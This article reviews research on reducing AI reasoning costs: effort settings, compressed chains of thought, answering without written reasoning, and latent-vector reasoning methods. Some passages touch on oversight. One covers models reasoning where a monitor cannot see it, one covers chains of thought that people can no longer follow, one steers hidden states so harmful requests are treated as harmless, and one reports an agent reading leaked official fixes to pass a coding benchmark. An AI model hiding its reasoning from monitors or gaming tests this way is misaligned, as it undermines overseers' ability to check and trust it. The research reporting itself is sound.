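Astra's reasoning was not necessarily two-thirds shorter. A third of the tokens at 2.5 times the price should have cost 17% less. If the token count includes input, Astra must have used a more expensive mix of tokens, probably because a model rereads less cached text, which is cheap, in a run with fewer turns. If the count covers only output, the cost of input must have risen. Astra may also be a larger model that does more computation per token. If so, the provider saved less than two-thirds of the compute.

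Comparing effort settings within one model avoids that problem. Astra cost $0.82 per task on the Intelligence Index at low effort and $3.26 at maximum effort. Every setting from low to maximum was on the cost frontier, meaning that no other model the firm tested scored higher for the same money or less. Each increase in effort therefore raised the score somewhat. Low effort cut Astra's output by 81% on version 5.0 of the index. Switching reasoning off had cut it by 80% on slightly earlier versions, so low effort seems to save nearly as much text as using no reasoning.

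### When extra reasoning is wasted

Sun and colleagues ran eight models at different effort settings on two sets of exam questions and two agentic coding benchmarks. To measure waste, they compared costs on tasks that a model solved at every setting, where the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. More typically, on Terminal-Bench, going from low to extra-high effort multiplied the cost by 2.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and by 3 for Claude Sonnet 5.

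Only part of the extra cost was for reasoning. On SWE-Bench Pro, which tests models on fixing real software projects, Sol's average cost rose from $0.27 to $1.24. Input accounted for $0.43 of the increase, because the average number of calls to the model rose from 14.7 to 28.4. The agents also checked their work more at high effort, whether or not they succeeded.

Turning reasoning off could raise costs, because a little reasoning in each turn can reduce the number of turns. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model in the same family, averaged 21.5 calls per task with no reasoning and 5.4 at low effort. It cost 4.6 times as much without reasoning because it had to process its growing record many more times.

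When Sol went from high to extra-high effort on Terminal-Bench, it solved five new tasks but failed eight it had solved before, so its total fell from 76 to 73 out of 89. But the team ran each agentic task only once per setting, and in a separate check with four runs per task, such reversals were about as common as chance would predict. The result is a reason not to assume that more effort always helps, but it isn't good evidence that long reasoning makes a model worse.

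Some of the benefit of high effort on SWE-Bench Pro came from looking up the answer rather than reasoning. The projects' stored history sometimes contained the official fix, and Sol read it on 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at extra-high. When the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, Sol's success rate at extra-high effort dropped from 77% to 59%. Benchmarks with leaks like this can exaggerate how much performance a customer loses by choosing a lower setting.

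The benefit of more reasoning effort depends on the model and the task. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro graded 200 proofs with about 2,400 reasoning tokens each and then with about 10,400. It agreed with the reference grades 84% of the time in both cases, but the cost rose from $7.07 to $28.61. On the same kind of task, the open model GPT-OSS-120B improved from 72% agreement at its lowest effort setting to 84% at extra-high.

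The best models often benefit from longer chains on hard problems. *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of data analysis for businesses, found that GPT-6 and Claude models improved with every increase in effort, gaining 1.9 to 11.5 points from the step between high and extra-high. Several other models did slightly worse at some higher settings, but within the margin of error. *SciResearch-Eval* (2026) reports that the Claude 5.5 models gained steeply on one group of scientific tasks but used many tokens, while Qwen3.8 reasoned at length and still did poorly. In *CaveBench* (2026), which tests physical reasoning from images, going from low to high effort raised Sol's score from 59.5% to 74% and lowered Gemini's from 15.5% to 8%.

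Models can't reliably tell in advance where high effort will help. When Sun and colleagues had models pick an effort setting from the task description, the models' choices were not consistently better than random ones. A simpler policy worked better. It tries the lowest setting first and retries at the highest only if an external check finds the answer wrong. Compared with always using the highest setting, the median saving across models was 25% on AIME problems, 42% on graduate-level science questions and 16% on the corrected SWE-Bench Pro, after counting the cost of failed first attempts. Success rates were at least as high, partly because the policy allows two attempts. But it requires a reliable way to check answers, which many customers don't have.

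### Telegraphic chains

Pressure to save tokens also changes how a model writes. As Thinking Machines trained Inkling, the model gradually dropped grammatical words from its chain of thought. The company had not rewarded this style directly and attributes it to the pressure for efficiency alone. It considers the text still comprehensible and found that the final answers were unaffected. It adds that Cognition, which makes coding agents, noticed a similar effect while training SWE-1.7.

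Dropping words can save many tokens. The forty-token calculation for the train question could shrink to "14:50+1h35=16:25", which takes about a dozen tokens. Anyone who has seen the question can still understand it. A chain of thousands of tokens in this style would be much harder to follow, particularly if it used abbreviations the model had introduced much earlier.

Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, tested the mechanism on a small scale by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences, with a penalty for length. Each sentence had a longer and a shorter correct form, such as with or without the optional word "that". People choose between such forms according to context. With any length penalty, the model left out "that" more than 98% of the time, unless training also penalized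 it for drifting from its original behavior. Adding this second penalty made the change more gradual.

The habit carried over to phrases with an optional "that" which were not in the training data. It spread less readily to unrelated constructions. Of the four the researchers tested, only one shifted towards the shorter form, and only without the penalty for drifting.

Clark and colleagues also analysed replies to users from nine leading or near-leading models. All nine used more rare word combinations than human writers did, and most used other hard-to-read constructions, such as long strings of nouns. Because the analysis covered replies, it is only indirect evidence about hidden reasoning. The trend can be reversed, since Claude Opus 5.5 was easier to read than Opus 5 on 19 of 21 measures.

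Neither Clark's team nor Thinking Machines tested how well people understand a compressed chain. Moderate compression probably makes a chain somewhat harder to follow, and extreme compression would probably make it impossible to follow, but nobody has shown where the limit is.

### Answering with no written reasoning

The most extreme way to shorten a chain of thought is to write no reasoning at all. *Think Fast*, a 2026 study, examines how much a model can do this way. Ward, Gould and Woodruff summarize it in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, where "No-CoT" means without a chain of thought. The *Think Fast* researchers wanted to know how much reasoning a model could do without a monitor seeing it, but their results also indicate how much written reasoning a customer could do without.

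Researchers tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, programming, factual knowledge, tool use and safety-related questions. Prompts and restrictions on the output format kept the models from writing any reasoning before they answered.

The team measured the difficulty of each question in two ways. The first was the time a person would need with a calculator, pencil and paper. Some of these times came from existing data or small trials, and Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the rest. The second was the number of reasoning tokens in the shortest successful chain from eight attempts by o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. The team dropped questions that o3-mini never solved.

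For each model, they then fitted a curve relating the chance of success to the human time *t*:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*a* − *b* log *t*))

The constants *a* and *b* come from the model's results. The no-CoT time horizon is the *t* at which the chance is 50%, where log *t* = *a* ÷ *b*. The same method gives a token horizon when o3-mini's tokens are used in place of human time.

GPT-5.5 had the longest horizons, at about three minutes and 1,500 tokens. Across the models, the time horizon doubled every 373 days (95% confidence interval 167 to 691 days) and the token horizon every 437 days. If the trends continue, the horizons will reach about 7 minutes and 3,700 tokens by 2028, and about 25 minutes and 12,000 tokens by 2030. The doubling time changed little when the researchers left out any single model or used only questions with measured human times.

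Ward and colleagues regard these horizons as lower bounds, because reasoning models may do worse when forced to answer in an unfamiliar way. Memorized facts could instead inflate the horizons, since some of the benchmarks test recall. The horizons also overstate what would be useful to a customer, because a model that fails half the time is rarely good enough.

Even if the 1,500-token figure is accurate, that is short compared with the chains that make reasoning expensive. GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort writes about 9,000 reasoning tokens for a single reply. Leaving out the written reasoning altogether may suit many quick questions, but those account for a small part of the total cost.

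The gap between what models can do with and without written reasoning also seems to be widening. Ward and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that the length of software tasks models can do with a chain of thought doubles every 182 days. At these rates, task length grows fourfold in a year with written reasoning and twofold without it. The two estimates use different tasks, so the comparison is loose, but tasks that require written reasoning are apparently becoming a larger share of what models can do.

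### How much text can go without a new architecture

The largest cuts in token use at equal or better scores are about two-thirds. Inkling matched Nemotron with a third as many tokens, and Astra matched Claude Fable 5.1 on the Intelligence Index with about a third as much output. These comparisons also reflect differences in size and training, so a developer that only shortened an existing model's chains of thought might save less.

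Within a single model, the savings depend on knowing which tasks are easy. On the coding tasks that Sun and colleagues' models solved at every effort setting, low effort cost 60% to 81% less than extra-high effort in the cases above and for GPT-5.6 Luna. Without knowing in advance which tasks those were, trying low effort first saved 16% to 42%. The best models keep improving on hard problems as they write more, so there may be little to cut there without losing accuracy.

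For a mixture of tasks, a cut of half is therefore a cautious estimate and two-thirds an optimistic one. Either makes a large difference to the case for latent reasoning. The table uses the earlier example, in which 4,500 latent steps replace a chain of 30,000 tokens, and assumes cost is proportional to the number of steps. The last column also assumes that speculative decoding makes generating written text 2.67 times as fast but doesn't speed up latent steps.

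| Written chain | Step ratio | Saving from latent steps | Saving if text uses speculative decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 tokens (no cut) | 0.15 | 85% | 60% |
| 15,000 tokens (cut by half) | 0.30 | 70% | 20% |
| 10,000 tokens (cut by two-thirds) | 0.45 | 55% | none (20% dearer) |

A developer might also be able to shorten the latent phase, which would restore some of latent reasoning's advantage. But when a latent method is reported to save a lot over a written chain, the size of the saving depends heavily on how wordy that chain was.

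## Replacing written steps with hidden states

Models that reason in hidden states can use about a third as many steps as a short written chain of thought, or an eighth as many as a wordy one. On hard mathematics problems, one recent method also needs about a third as many steps, but it keeps part of the reasoning in text. Methods that compress the whole chain into about ten vectors do much worse on these problems. In several tests, models answered almost as well after researchers removed or replaced the vectors, which suggests that some of the savings came from skipping reasoning the task didn't require.

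### How Coconut learns to skip words

In its latent phase, Coconut uses the last hidden state as the next input, instead of the vector of a chosen token as in ordinary generation. The two vectors have the same length, so the network needs no new parts. Hao and colleagues started the latent phase right after the question and fixed the number of thoughts in advance. Using a small classifier to end the phase worked about equally well.

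Ordinary training doesn't prepare a model to read its own hidden states as input, so Coconut introduces them in stages. One school mathematics problem in the training data concerns John, who cuts his grass to 2 inches whenever it reaches 4. It grows half an inch a month, each cut costs $100, and the question is what he pays per year. The written chain has four steps:

4 − 2 = 2

2 ÷ 0.5 = 4

12 ÷ 4 = 3

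100 × 3 = 300

The model first trains on the whole chain. Over the next three stages, two continuous thoughts replace the first step, then four replace the first two steps, then six replace the first three. The final stage also removes any remaining text from the chain, so the model goes from the question through six thoughts to "300".

At every stage, training scores the model only on the remaining text. A thought doesn't have to encode the deleted words, so the model can store whatever helps it with the later steps. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, GPT-2 reached 34.1% accuracy when trained in stages, but only 14.4% when Hao and colleagues skipped straight to the final stage. That was slightly below the 16.5% it reached when trained to answer directly. When trained on written chains, it reached 42.9%.

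### Why training becomes serial

When a model trains on written chains, every token already exists, so it can process them all in parallel, as in prefill. A continuous thought doesn't exist until the model has computed it, and the next thought depends on it. During training, Coconut therefore needs *n* + 1 forward passes in sequence for *n* thoughts, even with a KV cache. Each thought takes one pass, and the last pass predicts the remaining text.

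The need for consecutive passes during training hardly matters when a model uses only a few latent thoughts. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained models of seven to eight billion parameters with five thoughts in about an hour on eight chips, while training on written chains took about four hours. But replacing a chain of 30,000 tokens at a step ratio of 0.15 would require 4,501 consecutive passes for each training example, compared with one for the written chain.

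Long latent chains are also harder to learn. The training signal comes from the text after the last thought and has to travel back through every pass to reach the first thought. In *CODI*, Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025) list this as a weakness of their system, which has only six thoughts, and expect it to get worse with longer chains.

Continuous thoughts also pose a problem for reinforcement learning, the main way of training reasoning models. It usually raises or lowers the probability of the tokens in each attempt, but a continuous thought has no token probability. Kshirsagar cites two groups that found no significant gain from applying reinforcement learning to latent models, although some later methods have benefited from it.

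### How CODI distils a chain into six vectors

CODI does without the stages and trains a single model on two tasks at once. As the teacher, the model learns to write out the chain of thought and then the answer. As the student, it learns to produce six continuous thoughts after the question and then the answer.

The two tasks meet at one token, the colon in "The answer is:". When the teacher reaches the colon, its hidden states reflect the whole written chain. Training pushes the student's hidden states at the colon towards the teacher's in every layer:

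total loss = teacher's error on the chain and answer + student's error on the answer + *γ* × average difference between their hidden states at the colon

The number *γ* sets the weight of the last term. Without that term, GPT-2's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 43.7% to 24.5%. Shen and colleagues also cut the last step from the teacher's chain because it contains the answer. With that step left in, the teacher could copy the answer from it, so the teacher's hidden states at the colon would reflect less of the reasoning, and the student's accuracy fell to 31.7%.

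### How Latent Thoughts Tuning stabilizes the vectors

Hidden states differ systematically from the word vectors that a model normally receives as input. Small Llama models use the same table of vectors to read and write words, which limits the mismatch, but the eight-billion-parameter model has a separate table for each. *Latent Thoughts Tuning* (Liu, Min and Cheng, 2026) found that after two steps, Coconut's thoughts in the larger model were nearly identical for different questions. Coconut's average accuracy on four arithmetic benchmarks was 41.5% with that model, down from 50.3% with the three-billion-parameter model.

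Their remedy is to mix the hidden state with an average of word vectors, weighted by how likely the model thinks each word is to come next:

next input = *α* × hidden state + (1 − *α*) × sum over words of (probability × word vector)

The second part keeps the input close to vectors the model can already process. Training starts with ordinary written chains. Liu and colleagues then insert latent steps wherever the model gives the correct next token a low probability, and finally switch those steps to the mixed input. The eight-billion-parameter model averaged 68.8%, compared with 61.7% for written chains, and a small adapter between the two tables raised this to 70.3%. Without the mixing, accuracy fell to 45.3%.

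These accuracy gains don't necessarily reduce the compute needed for inference. The method inserts latent steps into the written chain and leaves the text in place, so a model may need more steps than before.

Mixing also works when latent steps replace the written reasoning. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) describes an eight-billion-parameter model that flags harmful requests and replies. With six mixed latent steps, the model scored 83.8 on a 100-point accuracy measure, about as well as a version that wrote out its reasoning. Plain Coconut scored 81.8 with the same number of steps.

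### Measured savings

The table gives results for Coconut, CODI and SLT, a more recent method from *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026). SLT alternates between latent steps and text, and keeps exact numbers and arithmetic in text. ProntoQA and ProsQA are logic puzzles about invented categories, MATH-500 is a set of competition problems, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions. Each pair of accuracies or times lists the written chain first and the latent method second.

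| Method and model | Benchmark | Text tokens before | Steps after | Step ratio | Accuracy | Time per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | GSM8K | 25.0 | 8.2 | 0.33 | 42.9% → 34.1% | 0.26 → 0.09 s |
| Coconut, GPT-2 | ProntoQA | 92.5 | 9.0 | 0.10 | 98.8% → 99.8% | 0.85 → 0.11 s |
| Coconut, GPT-2 | ProsQA | 49.4 | 14.2 | 0.29 | 77.5% → 97.0% | 0.47 → 0.15 s |
| CODI, GPT-2 | GSM8K, equations | 25.1 | 8 | 0.32 | 44.1% → 43.7% | 0.17 → 0.06 s |
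| CODI, GPT-2 | GSM8K, prose | 62.1 | 8 | 0.13 | 34.8% → 35.3% | 0.36 → 0.06 s |
| CODI, Llama 3.2 1B | GSM8K, equations | 25.4 | 8 | 0.31 | 61.6% → 55.6% | 0.73 → 0.27 s |
| CODI, Llama 3.2 1B | GSM8K, prose | 68.8 | 8 | 0.12 | 54.1% → 49.7% | 1.62 → 0.27 s |
| SLT, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 2,982 | 909 | 0.30 | 75.2% → 82.3% | – |
| SLT, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME 2024 | 7,500 | 2,279 | 0.30 | 16.6% → 26.9% | – |
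| SLT, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME 2025 | 6,815 | 1,724 | 0.25 | 19.8% → 25.8% | – |
| SLT, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPQA | 4,568 | 1,272 | 0.28 | 38.3% → 38.6% | – |

The Coconut counts include the few tokens of the answer, while the CODI counts leave out the answer but include the two markers around the thoughts. The times were measured on one problem at a time on an Nvidia A100 chip, so they don't show what a busy server would save. The times fell slightly less than the number of steps because the model still has to read the question and write the answer.

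CODI always takes eight steps, so the share of steps it saves depends on the length of the written chain it replaces. With Llama, it saved 88% of the steps when the chains were in prose but only 69% when they were equations such as "10 ÷ 5 = 2". Replacing prose with equations shortened the written chain by 63% and raised its accuracy from 54.1% to 61.6%, which is higher than CODI's accuracy with either format. Most of the saving on prose was therefore available without latent reasoning, using equations that people can still read.

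Adding more thoughts doesn't reliably recover lost accuracy. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) increased the number of thoughts Coconut used on school mathematics from six to 21. Accuracy stayed between 31% and 34%, while the speedup fell from 3.14 times to 1.38 times. Shen and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at six thoughts for both CODI and Coconut.

### Larger models and harder problems

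Researchers now use Coconut and CODI mainly as baselines, including in work on agents that use tools. Their main results came from models with at most about a billion parameters and chains of at most about 90 tokens. Newer tests show that these results don't carry over well to larger models.

Hao and colleagues already saw signs of this when they tried two larger models. Coconut raised GSM8K accuracy over direct answering by 5.7 points in a Llama model with three billion parameters, but by only 1.4 points in one with eight billion. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) likewise reports that Coconut improved between one and three billion parameters and then levelled off. According to *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026), no earlier latent method matched written chains on mathematics in models above a billion parameters, and the gap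 widened with size. The paper's looped model closes the gap on GSM8K at three billion parameters.

Very short latent chains lose more accuracy on harder problems. *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (2026) rebuilt Coconut and CODI on Qwen3-8B and tested them on MATH-500, where they scored 46.6% and 48.3% using about ten tokens per problem. Switch, a method the paper introduces, scored 79.3% after reinforcement learning but used 1,721 tokens. The gap was smaller on GSM8K, an easier benchmark, where the two older methods scored about 76% and Switch scored 89.2%.

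Better training has helped somewhat. *CALR* (2026) reports 55.7% on MATH-500 for an eight-billion-parameter model with 32 latent steps, compared with 34.6% for a two-billion-parameter model. The method in *Structural Process Supervision for Latent Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) beat CODI by about two points on competition mathematics, with output 87% shorter than written chains. Coconut couldn't be included in that comparison because it needs training chains with clearly separated steps, and the dataset's solutions were free-form.

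The SLT results are the most relevant to inference cost, because the written chains run to thousands of tokens and accuracy did not fall on any of the four tests. The average step ratio was 0.28, a saving of 72%. If training for brevity had first shortened the written chains by half without changing accuracy, the saving relative to those shorter chains would have been 43%. If it had shortened them by two-thirds, the saving would have been 15%.

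The model is also weak by current standards. With SLT it solved 27% of the 2024 AIME problems, while o1 solved 74% of them in 2024. It is unknown whether the same ratio would hold for the much longer chains of a leading model.

### Several lines of reasoning in one vector

The most ambitious argument for continuous thoughts is that one vector could hold several lines of reasoning at once, which is called superposition. Hao and colleagues built ProsQA to test this. Each puzzle lists facts such as "Tom is a terpus" and "Every terpus is a brimpus", and the solver must decide whether Tom is a lempus or a scrompus. Each fact links two points in a network, and the solver has to find a path from Tom to one of the two categories. On average, a puzzle has 23 points and 36 links, and its shortest solution is about four links long.

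A written chain searches a graph one path at a time. If it takes a wrong branch, the model has to detect the error and backtrack. Breadth-first search instead finds every point one link from the start, then every point two links away, and so on. If a latent thought, which is a single vector, can represent a whole set of points, the first thought can hold everything one link away and the second everything two links away. The number of thoughts then depends on the length of the shortest path, regardless of the number of branches. If every point led to three new ones and the target were four links away, there would be 81 four-link paths. A written search might have to try dozens of them, while four latent thoughts could cover them all.

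According to *The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026), Hanlin Zhu and colleagues showed theoretically that superposition lets transformers solve this kind of problem more efficiently. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language model theory, describes the result as parallel thinking far beyond what serial reasoning can do.

Hao and colleagues looked for such a search in a trained model by making it return to text after one or two thoughts. In one puzzle, the most probable next category after one thought was "lempus", at 0.33. After two thoughts it was "rorpus", on a different branch, at 0.87. They concluded that the model had kept several branches open and then dropped the worse ones.

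Later experiments showed that this search-like pattern doesn't require continuous thoughts. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) trained a version of GPT-2 through the same stages but used learned filler vectors in place of the hidden states that Coconut feeds back. The pattern still appeared, and the model's accuracy on ProsQA was 95.4%, compared with 98.0% for Coconut.

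Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found that GPT-2 trained with Coconut scored 99.0% on ProsQA with and without its thoughts. In three other models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, removing the thoughts lowered the score by at most one point. When they decoded the hidden states into words, the final answer already dominated at the first step. In a model that wrote out its chain of thought, the next link in the chain dominated early on, and the final answer took over only at the last step. The Coconut model had apparently computed the answer while reading the question and then copied it from thought to thought.

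Rizvi-Martel and colleagues did find superposition in small networks that they trained from scratch on a simplified version of the puzzles, with a vocabulary of 40 symbols. A four-layer network scored 96.2% with its thoughts and 16.0% without them. A vector can apparently hold several candidates, and a network can use them. The researchers suspect that ordinary training on text prevents this by teaching models to settle on a single token in their last layers. If so, developers couldn't easily add the ability to an existing language model.

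### How errors build up without words

A vector that represents several possible next steps at once may be bad at exact calculation. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Zou, Xiong and Liu, 2026) argues mathematically for this trade-off. When a model picks a token, it discards any small error in the hidden state that didn't change which token was most likely, whereas a continuous thought passes the error on to the next step. For example, if "16" is by far the most likely next token, a hidden state with a slight error still produces exactly "16", and the next step starts from an input without that error.

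Suppose each latent step adds random noise of average squared size *v* and multiplies any existing error by *L*. After *M* steps, the average squared error is

*v* × (1 − *L*^(2*M*)) ÷ (1 − *L*²)

When *L* is 1.1, the error after six steps is about ten times the noise from one step, and after 100 steps it is about 900 million times that noise. When *L* is 0.9, the error never exceeds about five times that noise. The danger for long latent chains therefore depends on whether the network amplifies or dampens errors, which the theorem does not determine. In the proof, *L* is the largest factor by which the network can magnify a difference, so actual errors may grow more slowly.

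Zou and colleagues use this trade-off to explain why Coconut beat written chains on ProsQA but lost to them on GSM8K. The evidence for that explanation is mixed. Coconut's high score on ProsQA doesn't depend on its thoughts, so the score is little evidence that they are good at exploring. On GSM8K, CODI came within half a point of written chains in the same small model, so six latent steps can be precise enough for simple arithmetic. The explanation is more plausible for longer calculations, and SLT's practice of keeping arithmetic in text fits it.

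Zou and colleagues also prove that Coconut must be trained in stages, because a model trained directly on the final stage starts from hidden states unlike those in valid reasoning. CODI avoids this problem by using the teacher's hidden states as a guide.

### Do the vectors do the reasoning?

Zhang and colleagues tested whether models using Coconut rely on their latent thoughts by changing the thoughts and checking whether the answers changed. In four models of seven to eight billion parameters, they identified the direction in the hidden states that separated harmful requests from harmless ones, then shifted the model's reasoning along it to make harmful requests look harmless. In Llama 3 8B, shifting the written chain led the model to comply in 50% of cases, while shifting the latent thoughts did so in 5%. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the rates were closer, at 12% and 10%.

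Another experiment swapped the reasoning between exam questions. When Llama 3 8B was given the written chain from a different question, it changed 53% of its answers and its accuracy fell from 63% to 43%. When it was given continuous thoughts from a different question, it changed 18% of its answers and its accuracy stayed at 61%.

These results show that the models made little use of their thoughts, but their training task barely required any. Zhang and colleagues had trained them on ProntoQA, which GPT-2 can solve with 99.9% accuracy after the same staged training without thoughts. The written chains were also probably much longer than five tokens, which would have given the researchers more places to intervene.

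A second set of experiments tested whether Coconut learns shortcuts. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on multiple-choice questions for which C was the correct answer 75% of the time. On a balanced test, about 70% of its wrong answers were C, compared with about 30% after normal training. In another experiment, each training question came with a passage full of material related to the correct answer. The model scored nearly 100% on test questions with such a passage, 13% without one, and almost zero when the passage pointed to a wrong answer.

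In the passage experiment, shortcut errors jumped from 20% to nearly 100% in the second round of training, when Coconut introduced its first latent steps. Zhang and colleagues attribute the jump to the latent steps, but a second round on the same biased data might have had a similar effect on a model that wrote out its reasoning.

Whether continuous thoughts affect accuracy depends on the task and the training. When Aswal and colleagues removed the thoughts on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic problems, Coconut's accuracy fell from 35.7% to 7.7% and CODI's from 41.8% to 25.6%. On ProsQA, removing them barely changed either model's accuracy. Liu and colleagues also found that ignoring the latent steps at test time lowered their models' accuracy on arithmetic by 6.5 to 9.1 points.

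Coconut may also lose useful behavior late in training. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) tracked how responsive the reasoning was, as a measure of its faithfulness. The measure stayed near 0.7 throughout training for written chains, but dropped for Coconut at about the point where a chain became fully latent. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) reports that mixing in examples from earlier stages, which still contain written steps, substantially improved accuracy. Aswal and colleagues tried something similar and got a lower score on GSM8K, 30.8%. Their model scored higher, 39.1%, with its latent thoughts removed, perhaps because it went back to writing out the steps.

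Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, studied CODI on a task with known intermediate results. The model starts with one number and repeatedly multiplies the result by the next number in a list, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by 50. With two or three steps, the researchers could read the intermediate results from the model's latent thoughts. They confirmed that the model used these results by corrupting an earlier input and then restoring the hidden state where the latent phase begins, which brought accuracy back to 100%.

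With four or more steps, only the last one or two intermediate results were visible. Giving the model up to 20 thoughts for a list of 31 steps did not make it work through more of the steps.

The model could take this shortcut because some multiplications lose information. Multiplying by 10 leaves only five possible remainders after division by 50. About 59% of the possible multipliers lose some information, so the final answer depends mostly on the last few numbers. When Liang and Pan divided by a prime number such as 41, no step lost information, accuracy dropped sharply, and the intermediate results disappeared from the thoughts. They found the same pattern in a second task without modular arithmetic. The networks were tiny, with three layers, but the failure matters for inference cost because the most expensive chains are those in which later steps depend on many earlier ones.

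### The chess experiment

Kshirsagar trained Qwen3-14B to explain a chess position in five written sections and then choose a move. He replaced the first two sections with four continuous thoughts and left the other three in text. When he replaced a third section, the share of legal moves fell from 48% to 19%, so he went back to four thoughts. Reinforcement learning then raised the share to 61%, compared with 52% for a model that wrote all five sections.

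Kshirsagar next changed the thoughts in several ways, before and after reinforcement learning. The table gives the share of legal moves in 100 positions. The unchanged model scored 58% in this run instead of 61%, which he attributes to small numerical differences between runs.

| Change to the four thoughts | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 58% |
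| Same average vector for every board | 48% | 58% |
| Random vectors of normal size | 48% | 60% |
| Removed | 44% | 57% |
| Replaced by padding | 39% | 53% |
| Replaced by zeros | 1% | 9% |

A vector that contained nothing about the board worked as well as the model's own thoughts. The collapse with zeros probably shows only that the model couldn't handle an input unlike any it was trained on. In a larger test after reinforcement learning, with 1,000 positions, removing the thoughts made performance slightly but statistically significantly worse, while replacing them with average or random vectors still made no detectable difference. Kshirsagar concludes that latent training improved the model's parameters and that the thoughts contributed little to its choice of move.

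This experiment was run by one independent researcher on one model. The three sections that remained in text may have contained whatever reasoning the model needed. The model also chose the best move only 9% to 10% of the time, about as often as if it had picked legal moves at random, so the experiment can't show what thoughts would contribute in a model that reasons well about chess.

### What a saving is worth if the vectors do nothing

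If a model answers equally well without its latent thoughts, the customer still pays less than for a written chain, but the thoughts add to the cost instead of producing the saving. On ProsQA, GPT-2 needed 49.4 tokens with written chains and scored 77.5%, while Coconut needed 14.2 steps and scored 97.0%. When Hao and colleagues used the same staged training but inserted no thoughts, the model needed 8.2 tokens and scored 95.5%. Almost all of the improvement came from training that gradually removed the written steps. The six thoughts added 73% to the length and at most 1.5 points to the score.

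If one average vector works for every board, there is another way to save most of the time the chess model spends on latent steps. The vector exists before the request arrives, so the server can process all four copies together with the prompt during prefill, instead of having the model generate four thoughts one after another.

On GSM8K, by contrast, Coconut's six latent thoughts improved accuracy by at least ten points. Models given the same staged training scored 21.6% with no thoughts, 24.1% with filler tokens and 34.1% with the latent thoughts. Written chains were still almost nine points better than Coconut.

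The step ratios of about 0.3 on arithmetic and competition problems are a better guide to savings on expensive tasks than Coconut's ratio of 0.10 on ProntoQA, which would predict a saving of 90% on a chain of 30,000 tokens. GPT-2 could solve ProntoQA without any intermediate steps, so that ratio doesn't show how far reasoning can be compressed when a problem requires it. The ratios near 0.3, however, come from models much weaker than those that now write the longest chains.

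## Blended words, invented symbols and thoughts formed while reading

A model can also cut its written reasoning without feeding hidden states back to itself. Training a model to reason in a small set of invented symbols shortened its output on mathematics by 63% to 91%, and its scores stayed within two points of those from a comparable written chain. But the same model scores far higher when it uses its own long written reasoning. Feeding a model blends of words requires no training, but independent tests found little or no saving. Having a model form thoughts while it reads the question cut the time spent on school mathematics by 62% but lowered accuracy by 18 points.

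### Soft Thinking

At each reasoning step, *Soft Thinking* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) feeds the model an average of the word vectors, weighted by probability, instead of a single chosen word. If "First" has a probability of 0.6 and "So" has 0.4 (invented figures), the next input is 60% of one vector plus 40% of the other. In practice, the average includes only the 10 or 15 most likely words. The reasoning ends when the end marker becomes the most likely token, and the model then writes its answer normally.

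Latent Thoughts Tuning mixes a blend like this with the hidden state, but the blend works on its own without further training. When Zhang and colleagues fed QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, raw hidden states instead, it solved no AIME problems and ran to the length limit every time.

Like a continuous thought, a blend takes a full forward pass and a position in the KV cache, and it also needs the vocabulary matrix to compute the probabilities, so the method saves money only if the model stops sooner. In *A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2026) reduce the computation in each step by replacing the vocabulary matrix with a small component during reasoning. They tested models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, where that matrix makes up a much larger share of the parameters than in a leading model.

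To make the model stop sooner, Zhang and colleagues added a rule called Cold Stop. At each step, the software calculates the entropy of the probabilities, a measure of uncertainty:

entropy = −sum over words of (probability × log of probability)

Entropy is zero when the model gives one word all the probability and 0.69 when it splits the probability equally between two. If entropy stays below a threshold (such as 0.1) for a set number of steps (such as 256), the software inserts the end marker. This rule also breaks loops in which the model repeats itself with low entropy.

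On four mathematics and science benchmarks, three models with 32 to 70 billion parameters used 12% to 22% fewer tokens than with written chains, and their average accuracy rose by 1.1 to 2.5 points. On three programming benchmarks, they used 16% to 19% fewer tokens.

These figures probably overstate the saving, because Zhang and colleagues reported results for whichever stopping thresholds worked best and counted tokens only in correct solutions. Without Cold Stop, QwQ-32B's correct solutions to AIME problems averaged 9,457 tokens, compared with 12,080 for written chains. But its average over all problems was 12,991, because failed attempts often looped. Cold Stop lowered that average to 11,445.

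Independent tests of Soft Thinking were less favorable. Shi, Asi and colleagues (2025), in *SwiReasoning*, ran Qwen3-8B on five mathematics and science benchmarks. On average, Soft Thinking used 2% more tokens than written chains and scored 77.5%, while written chains scored 78.9%. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, tested three 32-billion-parameter models on eight benchmarks and found that Soft Thinking lowered average accuracy by 2.3 to 6.4 points.

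### Why blends change so little

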